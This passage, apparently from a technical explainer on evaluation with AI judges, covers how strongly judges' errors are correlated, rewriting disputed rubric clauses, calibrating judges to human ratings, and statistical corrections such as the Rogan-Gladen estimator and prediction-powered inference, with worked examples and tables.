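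Stronger judges' mistakes are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
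| Six leading models and five open ones | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, which makes the majority in the top row look worse than it was. The three strong judges came from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still outperformed the more varied panel of eleven, so variety is worth little if it comes from adding poor judges.

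Because judges share errors, counting every grade as an independent vote also exaggerates the statistical evidence. Ten judges who each grade 100 answers, for example, don't provide 1,000 independent votes. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting votes this way produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the researchers counted each pair of answers once.

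Rao and Callison-Burch found that very different kinds of judge shared errors. In tests from September and October 2026, they used 84 mistakes that a classifier called Jev had made with high confidence. Unlike a language model, Jev chooses among permitted grades and writes no text. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated Jev's wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

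The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven data sets that used graded scales. On chatbot replies, for example, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with people. Combining the judges' votes never clearly beat the best single judge. Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model often saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

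The labels may be part of the explanation. Where several people had rated the items, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out. If so, adding another judge with the same rubric would not help, but telling the judges about the conventions might.

### Rewriting disputed clauses

Disagreement among judges could show where a rubric is unclear. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether rewriting those parts improves the grades. They set their hypotheses and analysis rules in advance and used the five judges from the run-to-run comparison.

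1. A language model split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied them to a small set of texts.
2. The researchers selected the clauses that caused the most disagreement among the judges.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses after reading the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. It saw no human grades.
4. The judges graded new texts with the original and edited rubrics.

As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The table gives the results for the SummEval summaries.

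| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha, the measure of agreement among the judges, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) but did not measurably change their agreement with the experts. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set. The HealthBench test was weak because they rewrote only five of its 34 criteria.

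The summary result makes sense because the editor could see that judges read a clause differently, but not how the experts had read it. Suppose judges disagree about whether "wait two days" satisfies the 48-hour rule. An editor can make them agree by declaring that it does, even if every physician would fail the answer for leaving out when the two days begin. A developer could instead use the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then ask an expert to settle them.

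### Learning how people use the scale

Expert grades can also correct a judge without changing the rubric. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, trained a small neural network to convert a language model's output into the rating that a particular person would give. They worked with conversations in which a chatbot helped someone with a computing problem:

1. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, on matters such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction.
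2. For each question, the researchers kept the probability of every possible answer, not just the most likely one.
3. The network combined all these probabilities to predict a person's rating of overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. Some of its parameters were common to all raters, and others were specific to one person.

The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to artificial conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations rated by their participants. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

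| Method | Error | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average rating | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own rating of satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same rating, adjusted for each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's own rating was worse than always guessing the average. Most of the improvement came from asking about specific qualities in addition to satisfaction. Without adjusting for individual raters, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.20.

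However, the reported error and correlation are hard to reconcile. On the artificial conversations, Hashemi and colleagues report an error of 0.40, about half that of always guessing the average rating. An error that low should imply a correlation of at least 0.87 over the same ratings, but they report a correlation of 0.40. The correlations support the more modest conclusion that the network helped considerably but was still far from reproducing people's ratings.

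When the researchers gave the network a person's answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation on real conversations rose to 0.72. The main weakness was therefore GPT-3.5's answers rather than the method of combining them. A newer judge might do much better.

*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper version of the approach, in which a language model grades several qualities in a single call and a small model trained on a few human labels converts the grades into one score. On SummEval, adjusting a single score gave a correlation of 0.60 with human scores, and using several qualities raised it to 0.74. The method does not need access to the judge's probabilities. In one test, ordinary grades gave a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.37 for full probabilities.

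Both methods learn how a judge's output relates to human ratings for a particular kind of text. Hashemi and colleagues trained theirs on artificial conversations and tested it on real ones, but only on the same subject. They also warn that the relationship may no longer hold if developers optimise their systems for the predicted score.

### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who needs only a system's overall pass rate can use a simpler correction. It requires two figures from a sample that experts have graded:

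- **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that the judge fails.

The observed pass rate includes good answers that the judge rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

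In the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. If it passes 50% of a new set of answers, the estimated share of good answers is (0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818, or about 57%. The estimate is higher than 50% because GPT-4o fails good answers more often than it passes bad ones. The correction does not identify which failed answers were good.

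Epidemiologists use the formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with an interval that reflects uncertainty about both the judge's error rates and the new answers.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.2 points when J is 0.818 and 10 points when J is 0.1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing. A judge that is only slightly better meets this assumption, but the resulting estimate is nearly useless.

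When an outcome is rare, a few errors by even a good judge can greatly change the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it then called 5% of a large collection similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. With one false match on the known pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would be 4.6%, and with five it would be negative. The study therefore includes uncertainty about the error rates in its intervals, and it states its assumption that those rates stay the same across all 65,704 pairs.

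### Combining many judge grades with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge to make them more precise. Experts grade a random sample of a system's answers, and the judge grades both that sample and all the other answers. In its basic form, the estimate is:

> estimated rate = experts' rate on the sample + (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

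Suppose experts pass 66% of a sample of 200 answers. The judge passes 57% of the same sample and 60% of 2,000 others. The judge is too strict, but its grades suggest that the sample was slightly worse than the rest by chance. The estimated expert pass rate is therefore 66% + (60% − 57%), or 69%.

A uniformly strict judge does no harm here, because the strictness cancels out when one of its rates is subtracted from the other. A noisy judge can make the estimate worse, so a refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight. If the judge's grades are poor predictors of the experts' grades, the weight approaches zero and the estimate falls back on the experts' sample alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, contrasts this with the error-rate correction, which becomes less stable as the judge gets worse.

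The benefit depends on the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. With plenty of judge grades and the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. In the fire-safety study the correlation was about 0.76, so the variance would fall by about 57%. A sample of 100 expert grades would then be as informative as about 230 without the judge. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be as informative as only about 110.

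With many judges, the saving in human labels is closer to the lower figure. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbots. If the choices were evenly split between two options, 100 human votes combined with that judge's predictions would be about as informative as 115 human votes alone. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to find the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 was likely to agree with people. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the system it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

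The answers that experts grade must be representative of all the answers the estimate covers. If experts grade only answers that look suspicious, their pass rate will be too low, and the basic formula won't correct it. A similar problem arises when a website uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings based on such votes.

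Both this method and the error-rate correction also treat the expert grades as correct, so the corrected pass rate reflects the majority's interpretation of any disputed rule.

### When a new system makes different errors

The error-rate correction is most attractive when a developer can measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures for every new system. Reusing them works only if the judge has the same error rates on each system's answers.

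Suppose experts would pass 50% of the answers from each of two systems, A and B. The judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.968 for A and only 0.80 for B, whose wrong answers are more persuasive. The table shows what happens if the developer corrects both pass rates using the sensitivity and specificity measured for A.

| System | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with A's figures |
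|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| B | 50% | 52.5% | 60.3% |

The correction is exact for A, but it widens B's false lead from 8.4 points to 10.3, because dividing by J enlarges false differences between systems as well as restoring true ones.

Fiedler found a more extreme case with biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The questions have known answers, so each system's true accuracy was known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

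| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, same figures for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate figures | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong system ahead, and correcting them with shared figures made the error much worse. Using separate figures removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better system, although it overstated the lead and its interval excluded the true value.

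PPI++ normally avoids the problem of shared figures because it needs an expert-graded sample from each system. Reusing one system's sample for another removes that protection. Fiedler shows that the weight must then equal 1/J to avoid bias, which makes the method identical to the error-rate correction.

To detect the problem, Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its interval. This requires some expert grades for every new system, which reduces the saving in expert work. The shared correction can fail even when the difference in J looks small. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other system. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.
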